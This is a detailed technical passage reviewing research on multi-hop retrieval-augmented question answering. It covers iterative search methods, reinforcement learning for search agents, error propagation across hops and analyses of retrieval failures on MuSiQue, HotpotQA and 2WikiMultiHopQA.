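The PAR2-RAG experiments don't include a single search with the original question. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Trees*, compare one with IRCoT, using 200 questions per dataset and a retriever that matches meanings. These are the F1 scores:

| Model and method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, single search | 29.8 | 50.6 | 56.9 |
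| GPT-4o-mini, IRCoT | 43.1 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, single search | 33.8 | 52.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IRCoT | 29.8 | 46.4 | 48.8 |

IRCoT helped GPT-4o-mini on all three datasets and hurt Qwen2.5-14B on all three. Some of the baseline scores in the paper come from earlier publications, so the comparison may be less controlled than it looks, but such a consistent reversal is unlikely to be chance. Model size alone can't explain it, since much smaller Flan-T5 models gained from IRCoT. More likely, Qwen wrote less useful intermediate sentences, which then made poor queries.

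Shi and colleagues' method supports this explanation. Before searching, the model splits the question into a tree of sub-questions. It drafts five trees, keeps one with the most common shape, and answers the sub-questions from the bottom up. This raised Qwen's average F1 to 63.3, almost level with GPT-4o-mini's 64.9. Qwen could evidently make good use of retrieved text when it had an explicit plan. But the method also rewrites failed queries and takes a vote among several answers, so the plan may not account for all of the improvement.

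### Searching broadly before following one chain

IRCoT and ReAct both follow a single line of inquiry. If an early search returns a misleading page, the next queries may be about that page. Li and colleagues call this premature commitment and designed PAR2-RAG to avoid it.

In the first stage, the model writes five queries about different parts of the question, and the program pools the results. In the second stage, the model drafts an answer from the pool, and another model checks whether the evidence is sufficient. If it is not, the checking model writes a more specific query and the cycle repeats. For the Lost Gravity question, the first stage could search for the ride's manufacturer, but its queries could name Mack Rides only if the model could produce the name without searching. The second stage can use the name once a search has found it. Comparison questions already name the things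 to look up, so the first stage might be enough for them.

With GPT-4.1, PAR2-RAG scored 11.7 points higher than IRCoT on MuSiQue and 7.6 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The paper's headline gain of 23.5% is the MuSiQue gain as a percentage of IRCoT's score. With the newer GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning, PAR2-RAG led by 6.1 and 8.2 points. When o3 wrote the answers, PAR2-RAG's first stage alone did about as well as the full method. A strong reasoning model may need little guidance between searches once it has a broad set of passages to read.

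PAR2-RAG can run more searches than IRCoT, but that probably doesn't explain its whole advantage. Li and colleagues varied the number of steps or queries from three to ten. All the methods generally improved up to five or seven, then levelled off or declined on some datasets. On 300 MuSiQue questions, PAR2-RAG's score rose from 61.0% with three to 68.0% with seven, then fell to 63.0% with ten. When a reasoning model wrote the answers, PAR2-RAG scored highest on MuSiQue with ten, so the best number also depends on the model.

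Planning can make search worse in a weaker system. In *Agent-Orchestrated Adaptive RAG*, Maharjan, Kaur and Molyet (2026) used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. When the system split MuSiQue questions into sub-questions, it found 60.4% of the key documents, down from 83.3%, and took more than three times as long to respond. This evidence is weak because one reported success rate, 0.063, is about 1 in 16, which suggests the test may have had only 16 questions.

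### Training a model to search

IRCoT and PAR2-RAG impose a search routine on the model. Training can instead change how the model searches. Chen and colleagues did this by fine-tuning models on successful ReAct runs by GPT-4, but good demonstrations are hard to collect in large numbers, as *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out. Reinforcement learning doesn't need them. The model tries many ways of answering a question, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

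*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known example. Its prompt tells the model to reason first, then write either a search query or an answer, each between its own pair of markers. A program detects these markers, runs each search and pastes the results into the text. The model can search several times, up to a fixed limit, and sees no examples of good searches. *ReSearch* (2025) uses a similar approach, also without labelled reasoning steps.

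The only reward is for the final answer, 1 if it exactly matches the reference and 0 if it does not. One of the two training algorithms that Jin and colleagues use, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose that two of five attempts at the Lost Gravity question end in the correct answer, "Germany". The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in the correct attempts and lowers it for the wrong ones. A search for "Mack Rides" that led to the right answer becomes more likely, although nobody marked that query as good, and so does a lucky guess. If all five attempts succeed or all five fail, the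 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

Training excludes the retrieved passages from this calculation because the model did not write them. Including them would also push the model towards reproducing whatever text the search engine returned. A separate penalty keeps the trained model close to the original.

#### How much of the gain comes from searching?

Jin and colleagues report average relative gains of 41% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 20% for a 3-billion-parameter one over methods that use retrieval without this training. The averages cover seven datasets, some of which contain single-hop questions.

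*AdaptR1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports exact-match scores that help separate the effect of searching from the effect of training. It tests each method with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 128 questions per dataset.

| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA (%) | HotpotQA (%) | MuSiQue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 3.1 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Untrained, single search | 7.8 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
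| Reinforcement learning, no search | 25.0 | 31.3 | 7.0 |
| Search-R1 | 35.2 | 43.8 | 17.2 |
| Graph-R1 | 58.6 | 55.5 | 37.5 |

Search-R1 scored 33.6 points higher on HotpotQA than the untrained model with a single search. But reinforcement learning without a search tool raised the closed-book score by 25 points. Part of that increase probably came from learning to give the short answers that exact match requires. The two trained models differed by 10.2, 12.5 and 10.2 points, which is a fairer estimate of what searching added. For the untrained model, a single search added at most 4.7 points.

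The untrained scores also make prompting look worse than it is. Bar Haim and colleagues reached about 45% on HotpotQA with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, just by improving the examples in a ReAct prompt. This shows that the untrained baseline was weak, but not that prompting is as good as training, because they used different questions and a different retriever.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, the gain from Search-R1 to Graph-R1 was larger than the gain from no search to Search-R1. Graph-R1 learns to search in much the same way as Search-R1, but it searches a network of linked facts instead of separate chunks of text. The information available to search seems to matter at least as much as how well the model has learned to search.

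### Which thoughts a trained model can skip

ReAct requires a thought before every action. Wang and colleagues tested whether a trained model needs them all. AdaptR1 lets the model write a short marker in place of a thought, and adds a bonus to the reward:

reward = F1 × (1 + 0.2 × b) if F1 is at least 0.6, and otherwise just F1

The bonus term b rises from 0 to at most 1 as the model skips more thoughts, so a perfect answer can earn up to 1.2. A poor answer earns no bonus, which removes the incentive to skip reasoning at the expense of accuracy.

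When Wang and colleagues added this to Graph-R1, the model wrote 70% less reasoning, and its average F1 over six datasets rose from 59.3 to 60.7. On HotpotQA it skipped every thought without losing accuracy. But it still had to write its queries, and a query about where Mack Rides is based puts the bridge entity into the text just as a thought would, so the result doesn't mean that the model combined the facts without writing down intermediate steps.

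On MuSiQue, the model kept about half of its thoughts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the early thoughts are the easiest to skip, because the first steps mostly gather facts and the last step has to combine them. In one version, the model skipped nearly all of its first two thoughts and hardly any of the third and fourth. But versions with slightly different bonuses gave very different patterns, so the evidence for a general rule about early and late steps is weak.

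Skipping the final thought was riskiest when the last step was a strict comparison of dates or numbers. One question asks which film's director died later, *The Hellions* or *Hum Kaun Hai?*. The model that skipped the thought chose *The Hellions*. Graph-R1 found both directors, compared the years of their deaths in writing and correctly chose *Hum Kaun Hai?*. This fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that written reasoning helps most with symbolic work, since comparing two dates is about the most symbolic step these questions involve.

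### When searching again makes answers worse

The most detailed evidence against repeated searching comes from questions about page images, such as slides and scanned reports. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TAEC*, compared ReAct with a single search on three datasets. Both methods used the same retriever, which returned up to five pages per search. The table gives ReAct's accuracy minus that of a single search, in percentage points.

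| Model | ViDoSeek | SlideVQA | MMLongBench-Doc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | +2.8 | −2.4 | +2.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | +0.3 | +4.0 | +4.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +0.1 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.1 | −2.6 | −0.4 |

ReAct did worse than a single search in four of the twelve comparisons, three of them with GPT-4o-mini, which is much older than the other models. Repeated searching explains only some of these losses. With Gemini on SlideVQA, ReAct did slightly better than a single search when it stopped after one search, but 8.2 points worse on the questions where it searched again. With GPT-4o-mini on ViDoSeek, questions where ReAct searched again also account for more than half of the loss. In the other two cases, nearly all of the loss was on questions that ReAct answered after one search. With Kimi-K3 on SlideVQA, by contrast, ReAct did 10.2 points better than a single search on the questions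 where it searched again.

#### Does the accumulated text get in the way?

Wu and colleagues' explanation is that old search results make the useful page harder to use. In their version of ReAct, every retrieved page stays in the context, and on ViDoSeek more than half of the pages were repeats. They divided the ViDoSeek questions by the number of searches that ReAct made with Gemini, then compared the two methods on each group:

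| Searches by ReAct | Questions | Single search (%) | ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 86.7 | 93.6 |
| 2–3 | 197 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| 4–5 | 84 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| 6 or more | 219 | 48.4 | 37.9 |

The single-search scores also fall from the first group to the last, so harder questions explain much of ReAct's decline. ReAct was ahead of single search in the first two groups but 10.5 points behind in the last. That gap may overstate the harm, because ReAct's own behaviour determined the groups. A run that was going badly for any reason would tend to continue and end up in the last group.

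Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in a controlled test of a related agent. They held the retrieved pages fixed, made sure the gold page was among them, and added unrelated text. Accuracy fell from 78.8% to 74.8% with 16,000 extra tokens and to 73.6% with 32,000. Irrelevant context therefore causes errors, though the effect is much smaller than the decline between the first and last groups in the table.

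TAEC, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, tracks what the question still requires. It uses this to choose which pages to show the model and to shorten the record of unsuccessful searches. Across all twelve comparisons, TAEC averaged 66.8%, against 61.0% for ReAct and 60.3% for a single search. On ViDoSeek, it gained mainly by finding the gold page more often, rather than by giving the model a cleaner context. Among the questions on which ReAct had searched repeatedly, TAEC beat a version of the same agent without these additions by 14.0 points, and essentially all of that gain came from questions where only TAEC had found the gold page. When both versions found it, they were about equally accurate. On SlideVQA, about a third of the gain came from questions where both had found a gold page.

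These results carry over to text only in part. The unrelated material in the controlled test was text, and Allen-Zhu found that 500 unrelated tokens could make it much harder for a model to combine two facts in its prompt, so long text searches could have the same problem. But a second search helps on a ViDoSeek question only if the first missed its one gold page, while a bridge question over text often needs a second search even when the first succeeds. Text experiments also tend to involve much less material, with at most 15 paragraphs in IRCoT. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, ReAct could take only seven steps and received at most five sentences per search, so a build-up of old results is unlikely to explain its original score on HotpotQA.

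## How does an error at one hop affect the later hops?

A mistake about a bridge entity does more damage than one about the final fact, because the later hops depend on the bridge entity. In an example from Trivedi and colleagues' IRCoT paper, GPT-3 had to name the castle in the city where the performer of the album *A Collection 1984–1989* was born.

| Hop | Correct chain | GPT-3's chain without search |
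|---|---|---|
| Performer of the album | Jane Siberry | The The |
| Performer's birthplace | Toronto | London |
| Castle in that city | Casa Loma | Tower of London |

The The is a London band, and the Tower of London is a castle in London. GPT-3 made only one real mistake, at the first hop, and the rest follows from it. The same thing happened when it was asked to name the father-in-law of Queen Hyojeong, whose husband was King Heonjong of Joseon in Korea. GPT-3 said her husband was King Gojong, then correctly named Gojong's father. Someone who checked only the sentence about Gojong's father would find no error.

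A false step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. ReAct identified the wrong man as the developer of the dictator game but still came close to the right nationality, because both men were Israeli.

### A simple model of how errors add up

Suppose that each hop succeeds with probability q if the model starts it with the right entity, and that one wrong entity ruins everything after it. A question with n hops then comes out right with probability qⁿ. For q = 0.8:

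two hops: 0.8² = 0.64

four hops: 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

*Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on search agents, calls the spread of errors into later steps the snowball effect and argues that reliability falls exponentially as a run gets longer. The paper offers no measurements, and the fall is exponential only if the system never recovers from an error.

To allow for recovery, let c(k) be the probability that the system has the right entity after hop k, and let r be the chance that a hop returns it to the right path after an earlier mistake:

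c(k) = q × c(k − 1) + r × (1 − c(k − 1)), with c(0) = 1

With q = 0.8 and r = 0.1, the probability is 0.80, 0.66, 0.56 and 0.49 for one to four hops. Recovery adds 2 percentage points at two hops and 8 at four. For very long chains, the probability levels off at r ÷ (1 − q + r), which is one third here, instead of falling to zero.

The model treats all hops as equally hard, although the facts for later hops are often harder to find. It also assumes that errors are independent. If a system never fails on half of the questions and succeeds at each hop with probability 0.6 on the other half, its average success rate at the first hop is still 0.8. But it answers about 56% of four-hop questions correctly ((1 + 0.6⁴) ÷ 2), compared with 41% in the basic model. The model also leaves out correct answers that come from wrong chains, which are common.

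### Testing the model on four-hop questions

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, built a set of four-hop questions that allows a direct comparison with this model. One of them breaks down as follows:

1. Who wrote the play *Candida*? (George Bernard Shaw)
2. Which country was Shaw a citizen of? (Ireland)
3. How many different committees of three can seven candidates form? (35)
4. Which Irish party dates from 35 years before 1968? (Fine Gael, 1933)

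To make the questions, they took the answers to two-hop MuSiQue questions, looked up further facts about those answers in a dataset drawn from Wikidata, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the additional hops. Every question includes at least one calculation. They discarded any question that two or more of four small models could answer. Ten students then spent about 300 hours checking facts and arithmetic, which left 967 test questions. Another 10,296 questions are for training. In the tests described here, the model chooses from four options.

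Writing out the steps raised the scores of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Max by 18 to 28 points, much more than on the three standard datasets. The calculations are probably a major reason, since Sprague and colleagues found that written reasoning helps most with mathematics and symbolic work.

Gu and colleagues also tested each hop as a separate question, with the correct answers to the earlier hops filled in. Multiplying the four accuracies gives the simple model's forecast for the whole question, without having to assume that the hops are equally hard. For GPT-5.4 with chain-of-thought, the forecast is

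0.938 × 0.957 × 0.927 × 0.796 ≈ 0.66

| Model | Direct, forecast (%) | Direct, actual (%) | Chain-of-thought, forecast (%) | Chain-of-thought, actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.7 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.9 | 55.4 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.5 | 44.9 | 65.4 | 72.6 |

The forecasts are at most 8 points too low, which is close for such a crude model, but part of the agreement is luck. The model implies that a system that gets all four hops right separately will always get the whole question right. Averaged over the systems tested, direct answering succeeded on only about 60% of such questions, which is another case of the compositionality gap. The totals can still match only if the systems often answered the whole question correctly after getting at least one separate hop wrong. If GPT-5.4 was typical, it did so on roughly 40% of the questions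 where it missed a hop, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The options help explain this. A model that miscounts the committees as 34 will look for an Irish party founded in 1934. Fine Gael is still the closest choice, because the other three options date from 1926 or earlier.

#### Missing facts and inherited mistakes

Chain-of-thought helped most when the model could answer all four single-hop questions. Its average gain was then 21.9 points. The gain shrank with each additional hop that the model got wrong on its own, and with three wrong it was −0.7 points, as one would expect if written steps can't supply missing facts. (Some of the missing facts here are failed calculations, which more written work might have corrected.)

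Gu and colleagues measured the effect of earlier mistakes by testing each step in two ways, once with the correct answers to the previous steps and once with the model's own answers. With direct answering, the error rate at step 4 was 28.3% with the correct answers and 33.0% with the model's own. Inherited mistakes therefore added 4.7 percentage points, but most of the errors at step 4 occurred even when the earlier answers were correct. Chain-of-thought lowered the error rate at every step, but models still did worse with their own earlier answers than with the correct ones.

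This comparison probably understates how far errors spread when a model must write its own answer, because a model choosing from a list of options can still pick the right one after an earlier mistake. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain, because in the paper's separate tables the 15 models average about 35% errors at step 4 with correct earlier answers, which is higher than either figure in the comparison.

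Training can improve how a model uses its earlier answers. Training on the 10,296 additional questions raised the small model Qwen3-8B's score with direct answering from 25.7% to 53.6%. The untrained model reached 56.4% with chain-of-thought, so it must already have known many of the facts. Its starting score was probably lower than it would be on unselected questions, because it was one of the four models used to filter out easy ones. As the researchers supplied more of the correct earlier answers, the untrained model became less certain of the next answer under direct prompting, while the trained model became more certain. They conclude that training mainly taught the model to carry information from hop to hop.

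### A wrong name in the next query

When a system searches between hops, a wrong bridge entity also determines what it reads next. *HyperProve* (2026) describes a case where this happens to a search method that uses each intermediate answer to guide the next search. The correct chain for one four-hop question is California, Samuel Brannan, Sacramento, Rio Linda. The system found California but then accepted Francis J. Banfield instead of Brannan, without proper evidence. Its next search led to New York City, and it gave New Jersey as the final answer.

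The last two steps matched the passages the system had found. Those passages were real evidence, but about the wrong person, and they made the answer look better supported than a guess from memory. Checking only whether the last passage supports the last step could miss the mistake, because the mismatch is with the original question.

Wrong bridge entities cause a large share of retrieval failures in at least one system. *BridgeRAG* (2026), which picks a bridge passage and uses it to rank the others, reports a manual review of 50 questions for which the system did not retrieve both gold passages. The most common cause, at 38%, was that the first hop produced the wrong entity. The paper's percentages must be approximate, since some don't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 50.

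### A right answer that the next query leaves out

The second hop can also fail after the first has succeeded. Many systems split a question into sub-questions before a search has identified the bridge entity. The second sub-question then contains a phrase such as "this author" or "this place", which gives the retriever little to match.

A search can fail when its sub-question leaves out a name found at an earlier hop. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "lost-in-retrieval" in *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering*. One of their examples asks which region of Vietnam contains the birthplace of a man named John Phan, but refers to Vietnam only as the country of S-Fone, a mobile phone operator. The system correctly found that Phan was born in Da Nang. But its second sub-question asked which region of S-Fone "this place" was in, and the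 search returned a passage about the company, which was founded in Ho Chi Minh City. The system gave that city as its answer. When the second sub-question included the name Da Nang, the search found the correct region, the South Central Coast.

To see how common the problem is, they sampled 300 questions from each dataset and measured how much of the needed text appeared in the top two search results:

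| Query | MuSiQue (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (%) | HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-question | 55.5 | 57.5 | 54.7 |
| Second sub-question | 40.9 | 49.9 | 49.2 |
| Second sub-question, rewritten with the missing name | 58.8 | 54.3 | 61.8 |

On MuSiQue and HotpotQA, the rewritten second query did better than the first query, so the second fact was not especially hard to find once the query named the right thing. Some of the apparent extra difficulty at later hops comes from vaguely worded queries.

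The effect also reaches the final answers. When Zhu and colleagues removed the rewriting step from their system, ChainRAG, its F1 with GPT-4o-mini fell by 12.4 points on MuSiQue, 5.5 on HotpotQA and 2.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They attribute the small drop on 2WikiMultiHopQA to its many questions, such as comparison questions, that split into two independent parts.

Rewriting a sub-question to add a missing entity name doesn't always work. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) cites an average success rate of 79.3% for ChainRAG at recovering the missing entity. The paper's alternative is to write the sub-questions for a bridge question one at a time, using the earlier answers. In a basic search system, this scored 4.4 F1 points higher than rewriting on both MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but 1.7 points lower on HotpotQA. ReAct and IRCoT should also be less prone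 to missing entities, because they write each step after seeing the earlier results.

#### When a retrieved sentence loses its subject

Splitting passages into single sentences can also remove names from the evidence. Some systems do this because single sentences are easier to match with a query, but a sentence such as "He won the Academy Award for Best Actor" doesn't identify the actor without the sentence before it. If the model assigns the award to the wrong actor, it starts the next hop with the wrong entity even though the search found the right sentence.

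Lee and Lim tested this without running a search. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same gold and distracting passages in three forms and measured F1 on 200 questions per dataset:

| Form of the evidence | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passages | 49.2 | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| Separate sentences | 46.2 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Separate sentences, each labelled with its passage's subject | 47.9 | 64.6 | 65.2 |

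Splitting the passages lowered F1 by two to three points on every dataset, and the labels recovered at least half of the loss. Each difference is small for 200 questions, and exact match on MuSiQue did not improve with the labels (36.0% without, 35.5% with). But the F1 scores changed in a consistent direction across datasets, so the effect is probably real but modest.

### A gap that the model fills with a guess

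If a search finds nothing useful for one hop, a model that reasons in ordinary sentences will usually guess, and the guess looks just like a fact it has read. GPT-3 did this when it wrote that Pope John XXIII had died in Rome.

The method that Wan, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *π-CoT*, propose makes such gaps visible. A language model first translates the question into a query in Prolog, a programming language for logic. For the Lost Gravity question, the query might be:

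manufacturer("Lost Gravity", X), country(X, Y)

The system takes the parts in order. For each, it searches for passages, has the model extract the fact, and stores that fact in a small database. If it finds no manufacturer, X has no value and the query returns no solution, whereas an ordinary chain would have continued with a plausible company.

They ran this with Llama 3.3 70B on 500 questions per dataset, searching about 20 million short chunks of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a lookup failed because the database lacked a matching fact:

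| Dataset | When the search missed gold passages (%) | When the search found them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 56 | 12 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 70 | 17 |
| MuSiQue | 53 | 34 |

On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a lookup was more than four times as likely to fail when a passage had been missed. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this is an association. Obscure questions may be hard both to search for and to translate into a query. But a missed passage can also cause a failure directly, because the model can't extract a fact from a passage it doesn't have. On MuSiQue, a lookup failed on about a third of questions even with the gold passages retrieved, so better searching alone would still leave many chains with a failed lookup.

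Most failures came before the last hop, while the system was still looking for a bridge entity. On MuSiQue, an intermediate lookup failed on 37.4% of all questions and the final lookup on only 0.6%. The figures were 19.8% and 0.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 16.2% and 9.2% on HotpotQA. Some imbalance is inevitable, because a question that fails at an early hop never reaches the last one.

When the query returned no solution, the model still wrote a final answer from the passages and whatever facts it had collected. These are the exact-match scores in each case:

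| | HotpotQA (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (%) | MuSiQue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query returned a solution | 46.6 | 59.8 | 22.5 |
| Query returned no solution | 29.6 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

When the chain broke, the final answer was almost always wrong on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, but much less often on HotpotQA. One reason is that Llama could answer more HotpotQA questions from memory. Given only the question, its F1 was 24.1 on HotpotQA, 1.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4.2 on MuSiQue. Another reason is that Prolog requires names to match exactly, so a lookup on HotpotQA can fail even when the system has the right fact under a slightly different name. The model can still use that fact when it writes the final answer.

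### What happens when researchers insert a mistake

Most of these comparisons can't fully separate the effect of an early error from the difficulty of the question. Inserting an error into a run that would otherwise succeed is a better test.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, did this with a search agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They took three-hop MuSiQue questions that the agent had answered correctly, damaged the evidence at one hop, and let the agent continue from there. It could write new queries after the damage, so it had a chance to recover. For each chosen hop, they tried four kinds of damage on the same runs, which makes the number of failures roughly comparable:

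| Damage to the evidence | Runs that ended in a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Removed all search results | 33 |
| Replaced them with irrelevant documents | 28 |
| Added a false claim | 21 |
| Added outdated information | 18 |

Removing evidence caused 61 of the 100 failures, and adding misleading information caused 39. The additions probably caused fewer failures because they left the original passages in place, so the agent could still read the correct fact. The failures came from a small number of questions (22 for damage at the first hop, 18 at the second and 10 at the third), so the split could easily change in a larger test.

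In a second experiment, Pothuru and colleagues changed one fact inside an otherwise relevant passage. They call the false fact "absorbed" if it appears in a wrong final answer, and call the run "derailed" if it ends in some other wrong answer. In bridge questions, a false bridge entity usually doesn't appear in the answer, just as the name "The The" doesn't appear in "Tower of London". Counting only absorbed facts would therefore miss much of the damage, so they also record whether the false fact appears in a later search query.

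After a run failed, it was difficult to identify the hop where the researchers had altered a fact. An LLM judge read each failed run along with the correct answer. When the altered fact was at the second hop, the judge picked the right hop in 49% of 51 failures. Repeating the search at each hop in turn, to see which repeat corrected the answer, identified the right hop in 59%, which is not a significant improvement. The agent had written new queries in response to the false fact, so later steps could look as faulty as the one that caused the problem.

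#### Reasoning models often recover in mathematics

Models trained to reason at length can be very good at recovering from an inserted mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine such models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's reasoning at one of five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, and altered it in one of seven ways. Some alterations were harmless, such as a paraphrase, while others inserted a wrong step or a false mathematical claim. The model then generated eight continuations from the altered text.

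In most conditions, the models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts on nearly every problem, so r in the simple model was close to 1. Larger models recovered more often, and early alterations did more harm than late ones. Recovery also took longer reasoning, more than three times as long under some kinds of interference.

Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Paraphrasing the reasoning so far tended to remove these expressions, and accuracy fell even though the content stayed the same. A confident style may therefore make errors harder to correct. The verify-and-edit prompts for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, for example, have the model write two plain factual sentences with no expressions of doubt.

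These results probably don't carry over fully to multi-hop questions. A model can catch a multiplication error by redoing the calculation, but it can't work out who built a roller coaster that way. If it wrote that Vekoma, a Dutch manufacturer, built Lost Gravity, it could go on to answer "the Netherlands" without contradicting itself. To notice the mistake, it would have to recall that the builder was Mack Rides or find a passage that names the company.

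## When evidence is missing, is the retriever at fault?

When a system never finds a passage that it needs, such as one that names Mack Rides, researchers usually speak of a retrieval failure, as though the retriever had let the system down. The term covers three different problems:

- No query would have made the retriever return the passage.
- Some query would have returned it, but the system never made that query.
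- The retriever returned the passage, but the system did not get the needed fact from it.

A better retriever is the obvious remedy when no query finds the needed passage. It may help little if the system is searching for the wrong information, and not at all if the system already has the passage.

Estimates of how often retrieval is to blame range from almost always to rarely. In *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu and Wei (2026) classed 98.4% of LinearRAG's wrong answers on MuSiQue as retrieval misses. LinearRAG ranks passages once, using the original question and a graph of the entities that passages share. In *A-RAG*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted by hand 100 wrong MuSiQue answers from A-RAG, a search agent that chooses its own queries, running on GPT-5-mini. They attributed 82 to reasoning and 6 to an answer that was absent from the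 collection. But 38% of the reasoning category was badly chosen queries and runs that used up their searches, so about 31 of the 100 answers may also have lacked a needed passage.

### Queries that the system never makes

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, asked whether better queries could have found the passages A-RAG missed. One example is the MuSiQue question "Who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper The North Star?" Frederick Douglass published the newspaper, and the expected answer is his second wife, Helen Pitts Douglass.

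A-RAG first searched for the keywords "The North Star", "publisher" and "married". A top result mentioned William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper but did not publish it. The agent read Nell's biography and then searched for his wife. It never went back to the question of who the publisher was, although the passages about Douglass were in the collection.

Wei and colleagues call this search drift, meaning that the agent stops working on a sub-question it hasn't answered. *SoK* (2026), an overview of search agents, describes a related problem in which repeated rewording gradually moves the queries away from what the user asked. Search drift can also begin when the agent makes a query too early. Another question asks for the day of a feast in a city. To identify the city, the agent has to trace a song to its record label, then to a larger music company and that company's headquarters. A-RAG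 searched for "feast", "city" and "day" before it knew the city. It read 19 passages in 13 rounds and found no answer.

#### How a recovered passage proves the point

Nobody can try every possible query, so it is usually impossible to show that a passage was out of reach. The opposite is easy to show. With the retriever R and the collection K held fixed,

if R(u; K) contains passage p for some query u, then p was reachable

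So if a second system finds p with the same retriever and collection, the first system could have found it too. If the second system also misses p, we still don't know whether the first could have found it.

To apply this, Wei and colleagues built ExecutionRAG, which is A-RAG with a written list of open sub-questions. The model, GPT-4o-mini, the search tools and the collection stay the same. It works as follows:

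1. The system searches with the original question, and the model writes a list of sub-questions based on the question and the results.
2. The model picks an open sub-question and searches for it, keeping in view the original question and a note on what is still missing.
3. After reading the results, the model marks sub-questions as answered and records the supporting passages, or drops a sub-question and gives a reason.
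4. When nothing on the list is open, the model answers. After 15 rounds it has to answer with whatever it has.

A separate program prevents open sub-questions from silently disappearing, but the model alone decides whether a passage answers one. On the North Star question, the first search identified Douglass, and one more round found the passage about Helen Pitts. That passage had therefore been within A-RAG's reach. (In the printed run, one of the two sub-questions was still open when the system answered, so the stopping rule seems looser in practice than on paper.)

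#### What the list changed

Wei and colleagues ran both systems on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, with each of two embedding models, which match texts by meaning. They gave every wrong answer one cause:

| Cause | A-RAG, MiniLM | ExecutionRAG, MiniLM | A-RAG, Qwen3 | ExecutionRAG, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
| Reasoning error, including premature answers | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
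| Gave up | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
| Contained the reference answer, but the LLM judge rejected it | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 | 577 | 572 |

Missing-evidence failures fell by 148 with MiniLM and by 109 with Qwen3, but total failures fell by only 18 and 5. Instead, the system more often gave up or declared a sub-question answered too early. Wei and colleagues conclude that once the list has improved the search, the main remaining problem is judging whether the evidence is enough.

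Part of this shift comes from the labels. When A-RAG answers too early without a gold passage, the failure counts as missing evidence. When ExecutionRAG does the same after marking its sub-questions as answered, it counts as a reasoning error. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may undercount A-RAG's premature answers, but it may also exaggerate the drop in missing evidence. Suppose that ExecutionRAG made as many ordinary reasoning errors as A-RAG, and that the other 86 with MiniLM were premature answers without a gold passage. The comparable count would then be

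234 + 86 = 320

which is a drop of 62 instead of 148. With Qwen3, the same assumption leaves a drop of 33.

Matching passages adds some uncertainty as well. Wei and colleagues located gold passages in the collection by matching a 40-character piece of text, which worked for 87.9% of them. By their definition, the rest would count as never retrieved whatever the system found, which would inflate the missing-evidence category for both systems. The proof still holds for individual passages, but we can't tell from the table how common search drift is. Wei and colleagues also caution against using the table to measure this, because the two systems fail on different questions.

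#### Two totals for the same system

On MuSiQue with MiniLM, the reported accuracy is 44.9% for A-RAG and 50.2% for ExecutionRAG, a gain of 5.3 points. On 1,000 questions, 50.2% means 498 wrong answers, but the failure table lists 533, which would put accuracy at 46.7% and the gain at 1.8 points. Wei and colleagues explain that the 533 come from a separate pass for the failure analysis, and argue that the reduction in missing evidence is, if anything, understated. That may be true, but the accuracy gain looks less secure, because ExecutionRAG's two counts of wrong answers differ by 35, about twice the difference between ExecutionRAG and A-RAG in the table. With Qwen3, where the totals agree, accuracy rose by only half a point.

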